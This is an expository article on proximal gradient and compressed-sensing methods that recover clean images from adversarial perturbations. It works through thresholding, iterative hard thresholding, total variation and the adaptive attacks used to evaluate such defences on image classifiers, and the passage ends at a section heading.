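# Recovering clean images from adversarial inputs with proximal gradient methods

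## The recovery problem and the proximal gradient method

An adversarial image is an ordinary image with a small change, usually invisible to a person, that makes a neural network misclassify it. The best-established defence, adversarial training, trains the network to classify attacked images correctly. Recovery methods try to undo the change. They treat the attacked image as a damaged measurement of a clean one and solve for the clean image, much like removing noise or blur from a photograph. Proximal gradient methods are standard tools for such problems in signal processing. They alternate between fitting the data and enforcing an assumption about the solution. In the adversarial version of the problem, an attacker causes the damage and may know how the recovery method works.

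### Perturbations and the PGD attack

Let x be a clean image, written as a list of d values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. In CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. The attacker adds a perturbation δ and submits x' = x + δ. The attack succeeds if x' is a valid image, δ is within a size limit ε, and the classifier's top-scoring class for x' differs from y.

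The size of δ can be measured in several ways. The ℓ0 size is the number of changed pixels, the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any pixel. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives a perturbation of size 1 on all four measures. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of only 0.03, but an ℓ2 size of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 size of about 96. A limit on one measure therefore does little to limit the others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, adopted limits from the earlier literature: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Perturbations within these limits should not change the true label.

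The usual way to find δ is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. The attacker starts at x or at a random point within the limit, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, and moves in the direction that raises the loss. For an ℓ∞ limit the update is

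xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ),

where L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. Here the projection just clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They then trained networks to minimise the loss under this attack, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

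That 46% is a robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right under attack. Strictly, an image should count only if the classifier is right for every allowed perturbation, but nobody can check them all for a large network. A stronger attack might succeed where the one used failed, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. The tightness of the bound depends on the attack, and attacks differ enough that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a benchmark for them. The benchmark gives each attack the same number of passes through the network and scores how close it comes to the best result that any attack achieved.

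### Why recovery needs assumptions

The defender sees x' = x + δ and wants to recover x, but both x and δ are unknown. Any image u satisfies the equation if the perturbation is x' − u, so a picture of a cat could be the "clean version" of an attacked picture of a dog. A known limit ε on the perturbation's size rules out the cat but still allows every image within ε of x', including x' itself, for which the perturbation is zero.

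Something else has to single out the answer, and in these methods it is a prior, an assumption about the structure of clean images, of perturbations, or of both. In general form, the defender looks for a candidate image u and a candidate perturbation e that minimise

½‖x' − u − e‖² + λR(u) + μS(e).

The squared term is the data fit, which is small when the two parts add up to the observed image. R is a penalty that is low for plausible images, S is a penalty that is low for plausible perturbations, and λ and μ set their weights. Other kinds of data can be split in the same way. For example, Parikh and Boyd (2013), in *Proximal Algorithms*, split a table of numbers into a part with few non-zero entries, a low-rank part (one built from a few repeated patterns) and a small remainder, with one penalty for each.

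The split works only if the two penalties are low for different kinds of pattern. A smooth image with a handful of altered pixels separates well, because isolated spikes incur a large smoothness penalty but only a small penalty on the number of changed pixels. If the perturbation is smooth too, putting it in e does little or nothing to reduce the total penalty, and an attacker who knows R and S can search for such perturbations.

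If the defender makes no assumption about the perturbation and drops e, the problem becomes ordinary denoising, which means finding an image close to x' with a low penalty. Combettes and Pesquet (2009), in *Proximal Splitting Methods in Signal Processing*, point out that when the noise is Gaussian and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of an image, the minimiser is the most probable clean image given the data. Le, Repetti and Pustelnik (2023), in *Unfolded proximal neural networks for robust image Gaussian denoising*, start from the same estimate. This probabilistic justification does not apply to attacks, since an attacker does not draw δ from a Gaussian distribution. The minimisation is still well defined, but its success depends on whether real images and real perturbations have the assumed structure.

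### The proximal operator and soft thresholding

Many useful penalties have corners, where no gradient exists. The ℓ1 size is the standard example, because |u| has a kink at zero. The proximal operator gets round this. For a penalty g and a weight λ, it takes a point w to

prox(w) = the u that minimises λg(u) + ½‖u − w‖².

The resulting point balances a low penalty against closeness to w, and a larger λ gives more weight to the penalty. If g is convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with corners or hard walls), this point is unique.

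For the ℓ1 penalty, the answer has a simple formula. The sum splits into a separate problem for each entry, which is to minimise λ|u| + ½(u − w)² over a single number u. If the minimiser is positive, the derivative λ + u − w must be zero there, so u = w − λ, which is positive only if w > λ. Similarly, a negative minimiser is u = w + λ and requires w < −λ. If w lies between −λ and λ, the minimiser is zero, because moving u away from zero increases the penalty more than it reduces the squared-distance term. This operation, called soft thresholding, shrinks entries with magnitude above λ towards zero by λ and sets the rest to exactly zero.

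With threshold 1, the vector (3, −0.5, 1.2) becomes (2, 0, 0.2). For the last entry, the penalty and distance terms add up to 1.2 if it stays at 1.2, ½ · 1.2² = 0.72 if it is set to 0, and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 if it is set to 0.2, which is the least of the three. A drawback of the method is that it also subtracts 1 from the first entry, whose large value of 3 is presumably genuine.

The proximal operator of a convex penalty never moves two points further apart. If recovery applies this operator once, the outputs for x and x' therefore differ by at most the ℓ2 norm of δ. This is a weak form of stability, since it prevents the perturbation from growing but doesn't guarantee that it shrinks.

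### The proximal gradient step

Now let the objective be a smooth term f, such as the data fit, plus a penalty g. The proximal gradient method takes an ordinary gradient step on f and then applies the proximal operator of g:

uₖ₊₁ = prox( uₖ − t∇f(uₖ) ),

where t is the step size and the operator uses the weight t. In the general recovery problem, both gradients are the negative of the residual r = x' − u − e, the part of the image that the current candidates fail to explain. One iteration adds t·r to both u and e, and then applies the operator for λR to the first and the operator for μS to the second. The residual goes to both candidates equally, and the two operators decide how much of it each one keeps.

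The safe step size depends on how fast the gradient of f can change. Let L be its Lipschitz constant, meaning that the gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. If t is at most 1/L, the function

f(uₖ) + ∇f(uₖ)·(u − uₖ) + (1/2t)‖u − uₖ‖²

lies on or above f everywhere and touches it at uₖ. Add g to it and minimise, and the result is exactly the proximal gradient step. Each iteration thus finds the lowest point of a ceiling over the true objective, so the objective cannot rise. Above 1/L the ceiling can dip below f and this argument fails. Combettes and Pesquet give a different proof that covers step sizes up to, but not including, 2/L, so 1/L is the limit for guaranteed descent by this argument and 2/L is the limit for convergence.

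Minimising ½(2z − 6)² + 2|z| over a single number z shows both limits. The gradient of the first term is 4z − 12, so L = 4 and 1/L = ¼. At z = 0 the gradient is −12, so a gradient step of size ¼ leads to 3. The threshold is the step size times the penalty weight, ¼ · 2 = 0.5, and soft thresholding gives 2.5. At 2.5 the gradient is −2, so the gradient step leads back to 3 and thresholding returns 2.5 again. This is the minimiser, and the objective has fallen from 18 to 5.5. With step size ½, which is 2/L, the gradient step from 0 leads to 6, and thresholding by 1 gives 5. From 5, the gradient step leads to 1 and thresholding gives 0. The method keeps alternating between 0 and 5, and the objective stays at 18.

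The method arrives in one step in this example because the curvature is the same everywhere. Parikh and Boyd needed 127 iterations on a problem with an ℓ1 penalty, 500 measurements and 2,500 unknowns, or 23 with an accelerated version that extrapolates from the last two iterates. A recovery method has to run an iterative solve like this for every image it classifies.

Other priors fit the same template with a different proximal operator. To require that u lie in some set, we set g to zero inside the set and infinity outside it. The proximal operator is then projection, which maps a point to the nearest point of the set, and the method becomes projected gradient descent. The PGD attack is a related method that uses the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient itself and tries to raise a loss instead of lowering it. If the set contains all vectors with at most k non-zero entries, projection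 is hard thresholding, which keeps the k largest entries in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. Unlike soft thresholding, it does not shrink the entries it keeps, so with k = 2 it turns (3, −0.5, 1.2) into (3, 0, 1.2). This set is not convex, so the convergence results above do not cover it, and iterative hard thresholding needs separate guarantees. Some convex penalties have no simple formula for their proximal operator. For example, total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, generally needs an inner algorithm to compute it.

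### Where recovery can sit

The simplest arrangement runs recovery before the classifier, which takes the recovered image as input and needs no retraining. The prior applies to the pixels themselves or to a transform of them.

A defender can also use an image generator, a trained network G that turns a short vector z, called the latent code, into an image G(z). The defender minimises ½‖x' − G(z)‖² over z, sometimes with a penalty on z, and gives the resulting G(z) to the classifier. This assumes that G can produce clean images but mostly cannot reproduce the perturbation. The problem is not convex because G is a neural network, so gradient descent may stop at a poor z.

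Recovery can also happen inside the classifier. A layer can compute a sparse code, a short list of weights that rebuilds its input from a few learned building blocks, and pass the code to the next layer. As Pustelnik explains in *Mathematics of Computational Imaging Systems*, one proximal gradient iteration for this problem is a linear map followed by thresholding, which is also the form of an ordinary network layer. Designers can therefore write a fixed number of iterations as layers and train their parameters, a technique called unrolling.

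### Attacks that take the recovery step into account

A non-adaptive attack computes δ against the classifier alone, and the evaluator then runs the recovery step on the result. This tests whether recovery removes perturbations made without knowledge of it. An adaptive attack targets the whole system. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define it as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the stated limits. All of a defence's apparent robustness can disappear when a disturbance exploits the defence instead of ignoring it. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, tested a CIFAR-10 network with sparse coding layers. The network classified 33% of the images correctly under the heaviest random noise in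 their comparison, and 0.13% under an adaptive PGD attack of size 8/255.

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the loss through the recovery step, but that gradient may be useless. In the soft thresholding example with threshold 1, the entry −0.5 becomes 0, as would −0.4 or −0.6. The gradient there is zero, so a gradient attack does not change the entry, even though moving it below −1 would change the output. Projections and selection steps cause similar problems. Gradients can also vanish or explode over many iterations, even when every step is smooth.

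Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real recovery step r on the current image x', feeds r(x') to the classifier and computes the loss. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the derivative of r with that of a similar but differentiable function. Since recovery should return something close to its input, the identity function often works. The attacker then takes the classifier's gradient at r(x') and applies it directly to x'. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors matter little over many iterations. The replacement should be used only on the backward pass, because attacks that also used it on the forward pass were far weaker or failed completely.

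The technique broke several defences that had looked strong. Guo and colleagues had proposed, among other image transformations, dropping random pixels and filling them in by minimising total variation. Their strongest defences kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet in their own tests. Athalye and colleagues combined the identity stand-in with averaging over the random choices and reduced the accuracy of the strongest of these defences to 0%. Of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference, seven appeared robust because their gradients were unusable. The new attacks broke six completely and one partly.

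AutoAttack is now a standard test for ordinary classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which traced many failures of the PGD attack to its fixed step size and to a loss whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. AutoAttack runs four attacks: two PGD variants that adjust their own step size, one that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that uses no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They offered it as a "minimal test" for new defences. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its rankings, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely adopted framework of its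 kind.

RobustBench excludes most recovery methods because it does not accept classifiers with zero gradients, randomness, or an optimisation loop at test time. Croce and colleagues knew of no standard attack that measures such classifiers reliably, so each method needs an adaptive attack built by hand. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) built such attacks for nine defences that adapt to each input, seven of which alter the image before classification. The robust accuracy originally reported was too high for all nine. One defence fell from 79.2% to 66.6%, the same accuracy as its underlying classifier without the defence. Another fell from 69.7% to 33.7%, which was still better than the undefended classifier's 0% but took 176 times the computation. They also warn that the identity stand-in grows weaker when the defence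 runs many iterations, so a recovery method that survives an attack using it may have faced only a poor approximation.

Even a non-adaptive test can mislead. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no successful perturbation, so an evaluator who attacks a robust classifier and passes the output to a defence is testing the defence largely on clean images. Croce and colleagues found this problem in one published evaluation. The classifier scored 53.9% without the defence. With the defence, it scored 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack, but 52.2% when they transferred images that raised the loss as far as possible.

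### Closeness and correct classification

A recovered image can be close to the clean image without being classified correctly, and it can be classified correctly without being close. Imaging researchers usually measure closeness, either as an ℓ2 distance or as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score in decibels that rises as the mean squared error falls. The purpose of a defence is correct classification.

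Adversarial images are the clearest case in which closeness to the original doesn't guarantee correct classification. An attacked image within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 decibels relative to the original. In one of Pustelnik's denoising examples, the best method raises a noisy image from 14.1 to 28.2 decibels. By this measure, the attacked image is closer to its original than the denoised image is, yet the classifier still gets it wrong. A recovered image can also be blurred and differ noticeably from the original while its class remains obvious.

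The same gap appears after recovery. Athalye and colleagues examined Defense-GAN, a latent-code search tested on handwritten digits, and found codes z for which G(z) was close to the clean image but misclassified. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, because the generator can produce it. The actual search was imperfect, which disrupted this attack, and a second attack using a differentiable stand-in for the search succeeded on only 45% of images. Part of the measured robustness therefore came from errors in the search.

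Recovery theorems generally bound the distance between the recovered image and x. Such a bound guarantees correct classification only if the classifier gives the correct label to every image within that distance of x. An undefended network may classify images correctly only within a very small distance of x, and the recovery error must be even smaller for the guarantee to hold.

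## Removing a few altered pixels with iterative hard thresholding

An ℓ0 limit lets an attacker change only a few pixels but set each of them to any value. This limit suits recovery better than the others because a photograph and a few stray pixels have very different structure. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) built a defence on that difference in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2020) extended the defence to perturbations with a limited ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size in *Compressive Recovery Defense*.

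### The model and the algorithm

A frequency transform represents an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, such as cosine waves of different widths and directions. In most photographs, a small share of the weights, or coefficients, captures nearly all of the image, which is why JPEG compression can discard many of the others. In contrast, representing a single altered pixel takes almost every pattern, even though it occupies only one position in the image.

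Let F be the matrix whose columns are the patterns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and let x̂ be the coefficients of the clean image, so that x = Fx̂. Writing y for the attacked image, the model is

y = Fx̂ + e.

Bafna and colleagues assume that x̂ has k large entries and that the perturbation e has at most t non-zero entries. In the general recovery problem, this means replacing both penalties with limits on the number of non-zero entries. The proximal operator for such a limit is hard thresholding.

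The algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, takes a gradient step of size 1 on both unknowns. It computes the residual r = y − Fx̂ − e, adds Fᵀr to the coefficients and r to the pixel changes, and then keeps only the k largest coefficients and the t largest pixel changes. Because the patterns are at right angles, the two updates simplify to

x̂ ← the k largest entries of Fᵀ(y − e),
e ← the t largest entries of y − Fx̂,

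where both right-hand sides use the values from the previous iteration. Each unknown receives whatever the other one failed to explain. After a fixed number of iterations, the defender discards e and passes the image Fx̂ to the classifier. Keeping k coefficients blurs every image, attacked or not, so the defender trains the classifier on images compressed in the same way.

This example runs the algorithm on a four-pixel image. The orthonormal Hadamard basis consists of the patterns ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). The clean image is (2, 2, 2, 2), which is 4 times the first pattern. The attacker raises the second pixel by 3, so the defender observes (2, 5, 2, 2). The algorithm uses k = t = 1 and starts with both unknowns at zero.

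The first iteration estimates both unknowns from the whole image. The coefficient of the uniform pattern is (2 + 5 + 2 + 2)/2 = 5.5 and the other three have magnitude 1.5, so thresholding keeps only the 5.5. Among the pixels, it keeps only the 5. Both values are too high because each includes part of the other unknown's contribution to the image. The second iteration computes the coefficient from (2, 0, 2, 2), the image minus the estimated pixel change, which lowers it to 3. The first iteration's coefficient of 5.5 puts 2.75 in every pixel, so the estimated pixel change falls to 5 − 2.75 = 2.25.

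| Iteration | Coefficient of the uniform pattern | Change at the second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 4.375 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 2.8125 |
| Limit | 4 | 3 |

Once the algorithm has selected the right pattern and the right pixel, the new error in the coefficient is −½ times the old error in the pixel change, and the new error in the pixel change is −½ times the old error in the coefficient. Both errors therefore alternate in sign and shrink towards zero, so the recovered image approaches (2, 2, 2, 2).

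It is a little surprising that the method converges at all. The image part and the perturbation part can each reproduce y in full, so the gradient of the joint problem has Lipschitz constant L = 2. A step size of 1 therefore equals 2/L, the point at which the convex theory stops guaranteeing convergence. Without thresholding, the method fails. The first step sets both unknowns to y, so their sum is 2y and the residual is −y. The second step returns both to zero, and the cycle repeats. The limits k and t stop each unknown from copying the entire image.

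### Why sparse images and sparse perturbations separate

The guarantee rests on the restricted isometry property, a standard tool of compressed sensing, which is the theory of recovering sparse signals from linear measurements. A matrix A has this property with constant δ, for some class of sparse vectors z, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z in the class. When δ is small, the matrix nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors, although it may shrink other vectors to nothing. Here z contains the coefficients followed by the pixel changes, and A is F with the identity matrix placed beside it.

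The constant takes only a few lines to find. Let u hold k non-zero coefficients and v hold t non-zero pixel changes. Since F preserves length,

‖Fu + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2⟨Fu, v⟩,

and only the last term, the overlap between the image and the perturbation, can spoil the isometry. Suppose that no entry of F is larger in magnitude than √(c/n), where n is the number of pixels and c is a constant that depends on the transform. The overlap is a sum of products, each pairing one coefficient with one pixel through one entry of F, so it is at most √(c/n) times the ℓ1 size of u times the ℓ1 size of v. A vector with k non-zero entries has an ℓ1 size of at most √k times its length, and the same holds for v with √t. The overlap is therefore at most √(ckt/n)·‖u‖‖v‖. Twice the product ‖u‖‖v‖ never exceeds ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², which gives

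δ = √(ckt/n).

In the four-pixel example, every entry of the Hadamard matrix is ±½ = ±√(1/4), so c = 1, and δ is ½, the factor by which the errors shrank.

The same inequality implies that no picture can be concentrated in a few frequencies and a few pixels at once, which is an uncertainty principle. If a picture could be described exactly with either k patterns or t pixels, its overlap with itself would be its full squared length, which requires ckt/n to be at least 1. The defence depends on this principle. It would not work with a transform whose patterns were isolated spots, because c would then be close to n.

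Much less is possible without such structure. *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (2025) studies measurements from any matrix, where exact recovery may be impossible, and includes an NP-hardness result.

### What the error bounds allow

Write x̂ₖ for the k largest coefficients of the clean image and call the remainder, x̂ − x̂ₖ, the tail. If 27ckt/n is below 1, then after T iterations from zero the distance between the recovered coefficients and x̂ₖ is at most

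ρᵀ · √(‖x̂ₖ‖² + ‖e‖²) + τ · ‖x̂ − x̂ₖ‖,

with ρ = √(27ckt/n) and τ = √3 · √(1 + 2√(ckt/n)) / (1 − ρ). The superscript in ρᵀ is the number of iterations, so the first term vanishes as the algorithm runs, however large the pixel changes are. The second term stays. The 27 comes from two places. The proof has to cover the true selection, the old selection and the new one together, which triples both k and t and so multiplies kt by 9. Hard thresholding can also multiply an error by up to √3, which contributes another factor of 3 once squared. An alternative version of the guarantee needs only 8ckt/n below 1, at the price of an extra error term.

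The four-pixel example meets neither condition, since 27ckt/n is 6.75 and 8ckt/n is 2. It converges anyway because the conditions must guarantee recovery for every image and every perturbation of the given sparsity, and some of these pairs are ambiguous on four pixels. If pixel values may be negative, (−2, 2, 2, 2) could be the uniform image (2, 2, 2, 2) with its first pixel lowered by 4 or the striped image (−2, 2, −2, 2) with its third pixel raised by 4, and no algorithm could tell which. The observation (2, 5, 2, 2) has only one explanation with one pattern and one altered pixel, and the algorithm finds it.

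These conditions are hard to meet for real images. The entries of a one-dimensional cosine transform of length m are at most √(2/m), and each entry of a two-dimensional pattern is the product of two of them, so c = 4. The looser condition then requires kt to be below n/32, which is 32 for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, with 32 × 32 pixels. Protecting against two altered pixels allows a defender to keep at most 15 of the 1,024 coefficients, and protecting against ten allows only three. The stricter condition requires kt to be below 9.5.

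Dhaliwal and Hambrook enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 125 × 125 pixels, which raises the looser limit to about 488 and the stricter one to about 145. This helps the defender if the attacker alters pixels of the enlarged image. If the attack comes before the enlargement, each altered pixel spreads over about 15 new ones, so t grows by the same factor as n and the defender gains nothing.

Even when the conditions hold, the bound can be weak. For the enlarged image with k = 36 and t = 1, ρ is about 0.5 and τ is about 3.8, so the theorem allows an error almost four times the size of the tail. When only 36 of 15,625 coefficients are kept, the tail of a photograph contains most of its edges and all of its texture.

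The tail matters because genuine detail can take up the t places in e that are needed for the altered pixels. Suppose the clean image is (2, 2, 2, 6), where the bright last pixel is genuine detail, and keep k = t = 1. Without an attack, the algorithm puts the last pixel in e and recovers a uniform image of brightness 2. If an attacker raises the second pixel from 2 to 4, the last pixel still stands out more and takes the only place in e. The uniform pattern then has to fit the other three pixels, (2, 4, 2), so the recovered brightness rises to 2.67 everywhere. Part of the change reaches the classifier even though the attacker altered only one pixel, as the model assumes. The many strong edges in a real photograph can take up places in e in the same way.

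### Weaker guarantees for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations

If the attacker may change every pixel slightly, e is no longer sparse, so the algorithm cannot use sparsity to separate it from the image. For attacks with ℓ2 norm at most η, Dhaliwal and Hambrook use basis pursuit, which looks for the coefficients z with the smallest ℓ1 norm such that Fz lies within η of the observed image y. Since F is orthonormal, this amounts to soft thresholding the coefficients of y, with the threshold set so that the result is exactly η away from y. They also use basis pursuit against ℓ0 attacks, treating the pixel changes as additional unknowns and replacing the two counts with the ℓ1 norm, which makes the problem convex.

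The standard error bound for basis pursuit has one term for the tail and another proportional to η. For ℓ0 attacks, the magnitude of the perturbation drops out of the bound as the iterations proceed, but here it remains even if the clean image is exactly sparse. Without recovery, the error is at most η. The clean and recovered images both lie within η of the attacked image y, so by the triangle inequality recovery can increase the error to as much as 2η, and this worst case can occur. For example, suppose an attacker darkens the image (2, 2, 2, 2) to (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1. The coefficient of the uniform pattern drops from 4 to 3. Basis pursuit with η = 1 shrinks it further, to 2, and returns (1, 1, 1, 1), which is twice as far from the clean image as the attacked one was. The perturbation has the same shape as the image, so it cannot be separated from it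 using a prior on frequencies.

Against ℓ∞ attacks, Dhaliwal and Hambrook use the Dantzig selector, to which they add a constraint. The standard Dantzig selector minimises the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients while limiting the largest entry of Fᵀ(y − Fz), the residual expressed in frequencies. If F is orthonormal, this is soft thresholding by a fixed amount. That amount must be at least √n · ε to cover every perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of ε, because a perturbation shaped like one of the basis patterns can put its whole ℓ2 length, up to √n · ε, into one coefficient. For ε = 8/255, the threshold is about 1.0 at 32 × 32 pixels and about 3.9 at 125 × 125. The image's coefficients grow in the same proportion, so enlarging the image does not help.

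Dhaliwal and Hambrook correctly stress that their guarantees do not depend on how the attacker generated the perturbation, so they also hold against adaptive attacks. But the guarantees bound only a distance, and for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations that distance is at least comparable to the size of the attack.

The defender also has to know which limit the attacker is working under to choose the right algorithm. Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021) raised this objection in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* and proposed a defence that chooses the algorithm automatically and models the perturbation in the frequency domain instead of in pixels.

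### Results against attacks on the classifier alone

Dhaliwal and Hambrook report that the defence was effective against ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, although the theoretical guarantees are much weaker for the last two. The defence succeeds against ℓ0 attacks that ignore the recovery step because these attacks can choose any colour for a pixel and need not stay close to the original, and hard thresholding most easily finds pixels that differ greatly from their surroundings.

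Bafna and colleagues tested two ℓ0 attacks. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack uses the network's derivatives to pick the pixels that most affect the classification. The ℓ0 attack of Carlini and Wagner starts by letting every pixel change, finds a perturbation by gradient descent, restores the pixels that contribute least, and repeats until it can restore no more. Bafna and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which cover a small region of the image with a conspicuous pattern. On MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, they reported more than 75% accuracy with 55 altered pixels.

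The theory gives no guarantee at that level. With 784 pixels, even the looser condition requires kt to be below 24.5, so it fails for 55 altered pixels even with a single coefficient. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out a more basic problem. Earlier work had shown that altering 25 pixels of an MNIST digit is enough to change how people classify it. A defence that withstood every change of 55 pixels would therefore have to keep the original label on images in which people now see another digit. The 75% measures resistance to certain 55-pixel perturbations and is little evidence of resistance to the worst ones.

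One NeurIPS reviewer of *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (2018) praised its use of compressed sensing but objected that approximately recovering the large coefficients does not amount to a defence. The reviewer noticed large artefacts in one of the recovered images, suggested that an attacker might exploit them, and expected someone to find an attack that gets past the defence. The authors' reply did not change the reviewer's mind, since ℓ∞ attacks use small errors spread over many entries. Another reviewer asked whether the algorithm's determinism was a weakness, because an attacker can work out in advance what it will return. The abstract in the conference proceedings claims a defence against "worst-case" ℓ0 adversaries, but the version posted on 12 December 2018, four days after the conference, calls them "well known".

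### The adaptive test

Athalye and colleagues had argued earlier in 2018 that anyone who proposes a defence must also try an adaptive attack on it. Bafna and colleagues did not try one on their defence, but Tramèr and colleagues did two years later as part of a larger study.

Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and did not drop any after seeing the results. For each defence they read the paper and the source code, wrote down why the original evaluation might have missed something, and built an attack to match. They kept the attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss, adding complications only when something simpler had failed. Almost all of the defences had already faced some adaptive attack from their own developers, but the new attacks circumvented all thirteen.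 Tramèr and colleagues shared the findings with the developers beforehand, and in all but one case, where nobody replied, the developers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The sparse Fourier defence was one of the easier defences to attack. Tramèr and colleagues took the defence's code, placed the recovery step in front of the classifier as a differentiable function, and ran Carlini and Wagner's unmodified ℓ0 attack on the combination. They allowed up to 500 steps of gradient descent before each decision about which pixels to restore. They also accepted any wrong class instead of trying each one in turn, which is ten times faster but finds larger perturbations than necessary. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had reported 15 for a network with no defence, so by this measure the recovery step gave no protection.

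An attacker can still use gradients to attack the recovery step, even though hard thresholding is not differentiable everywhere. Hard thresholding jumps only when two entries tie for the last place in the selection. Everywhere else, a small enough change to the image leaves the selection as it was, and with the selection fixed every iteration is linear. Entries that are kept pass through with a slope of 1, and standard software computes the gradient of the whole procedure exactly. For the observed image (2, 5, 2, 2), the fully converged algorithm returns the average of the first, third and fourth pixels as the brightness of the whole image. The gradient of that brightness is ⅓ for each of those pixels and zero for the second, so an attacker can see from it which pixels still affect the result.

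A defender could remove the gradient on purpose, for instance by rounding the algorithm's output. Tramèr and colleagues leave this case to their readers as an exercise. Backward pass differentiable approximation was designed for this situation, and the unrounded algorithm would approximate the rounded one very accurately.

Randomising the recovery step makes an attack take more computation, because a perturbation that works for one random draw may fail for the next. The attacker can respond by running the step many times on the same image and following the average gradient, which approximates the gradient of the expected loss. Tramèr and colleagues also circumvented ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences, which they describe as similar in concept to the sparse Fourier defence but randomised.

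## Recovering smooth or low-rank images

Hard thresholding works by finding pixels that stand out, but none do when an attacker changes every pixel slightly. Defences against such attacks rely on larger patterns in the image. Some assume that clean images are piecewise smooth, with regions of nearly constant brightness separated by edges. Others treat the image as a matrix of pixel values and assume that it is nearly low-rank, so that a few repeated row patterns account for most of it. In both cases, the defender expects the perturbation to look like fine, irregular texture, which is neither piecewise smooth nor low-rank.

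### Total variation

The total variation of a signal u with n entries is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours:

TV(u) = |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂| + … + |uₙ − uₙ₋₁|.

For an image, the sum covers both horizontal and vertical neighbours. A rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total whether it happens in one jump or in ten small steps, so a sharp edge adds no more than a gradual one. A rise from 0 to 1 and back adds 2, however narrow the bump, so a texture that keeps rising and falling soon produces a large total.

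Two short signals show what the proximal operator does with a weight of 0.2. The first is a spike, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). By symmetry the answer has the form (a, a, b, a, a), and the operator minimises

½(4a² + (1 − b)²) + 0.2 · 2(b − a).

Setting the derivatives to zero gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, so the output is (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) and the contrast falls from 1 to 0.5. The second signal is an edge, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). The operator minimises ½(3a² + 3(1 − b)²) + 0.2(b − a), which gives a = 0.067 and b = 0.933. The edge keeps 87% of its contrast. With a weight of 0.4, the spike disappears and the edge keeps 73%.

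The difference comes from the width of the regions. Each boundary moves the regions on its two sides toward each other, shifting a region of m pixels by the weight divided by m. In a one-dimensional signal, a single bright pixel has two boundaries, and each lowers it by the full weight. In an image, the pixel has four neighbours, so it loses even more brightness.

*Modular proximal optimization for multidimensional total-variation regularization* (Barbero and Sra, 2014) describes a geometric way to compute the operator for a one-dimensional signal. The method plots the running total of the signal, draws a tube that extends above and below it by the weight, and pulls a string tight through the tube with both ends fixed. The slopes of the string are the operator's output. For the spike, the running total is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the string passes through 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1. The computing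 time grows linearly with the signal's length. Images have no such direct method, so solvers combine many one-dimensional problems or split the problem in some other way.

The examples also show which perturbations survive. In the edge signal, each output level is the average of three input pixels plus or minus a constant, so small changes that cancel within a region vanish. But if the attacker raises all three dark pixels by 0.03 and lowers all three bright ones by 0.03, the output levels move by exactly 0.03 and the operator removes none of the perturbation. Smoothing forces the attacker to use smoother perturbations, so the defence works only if the classifier resists them.

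### Dropping pixels and smoothing the rest

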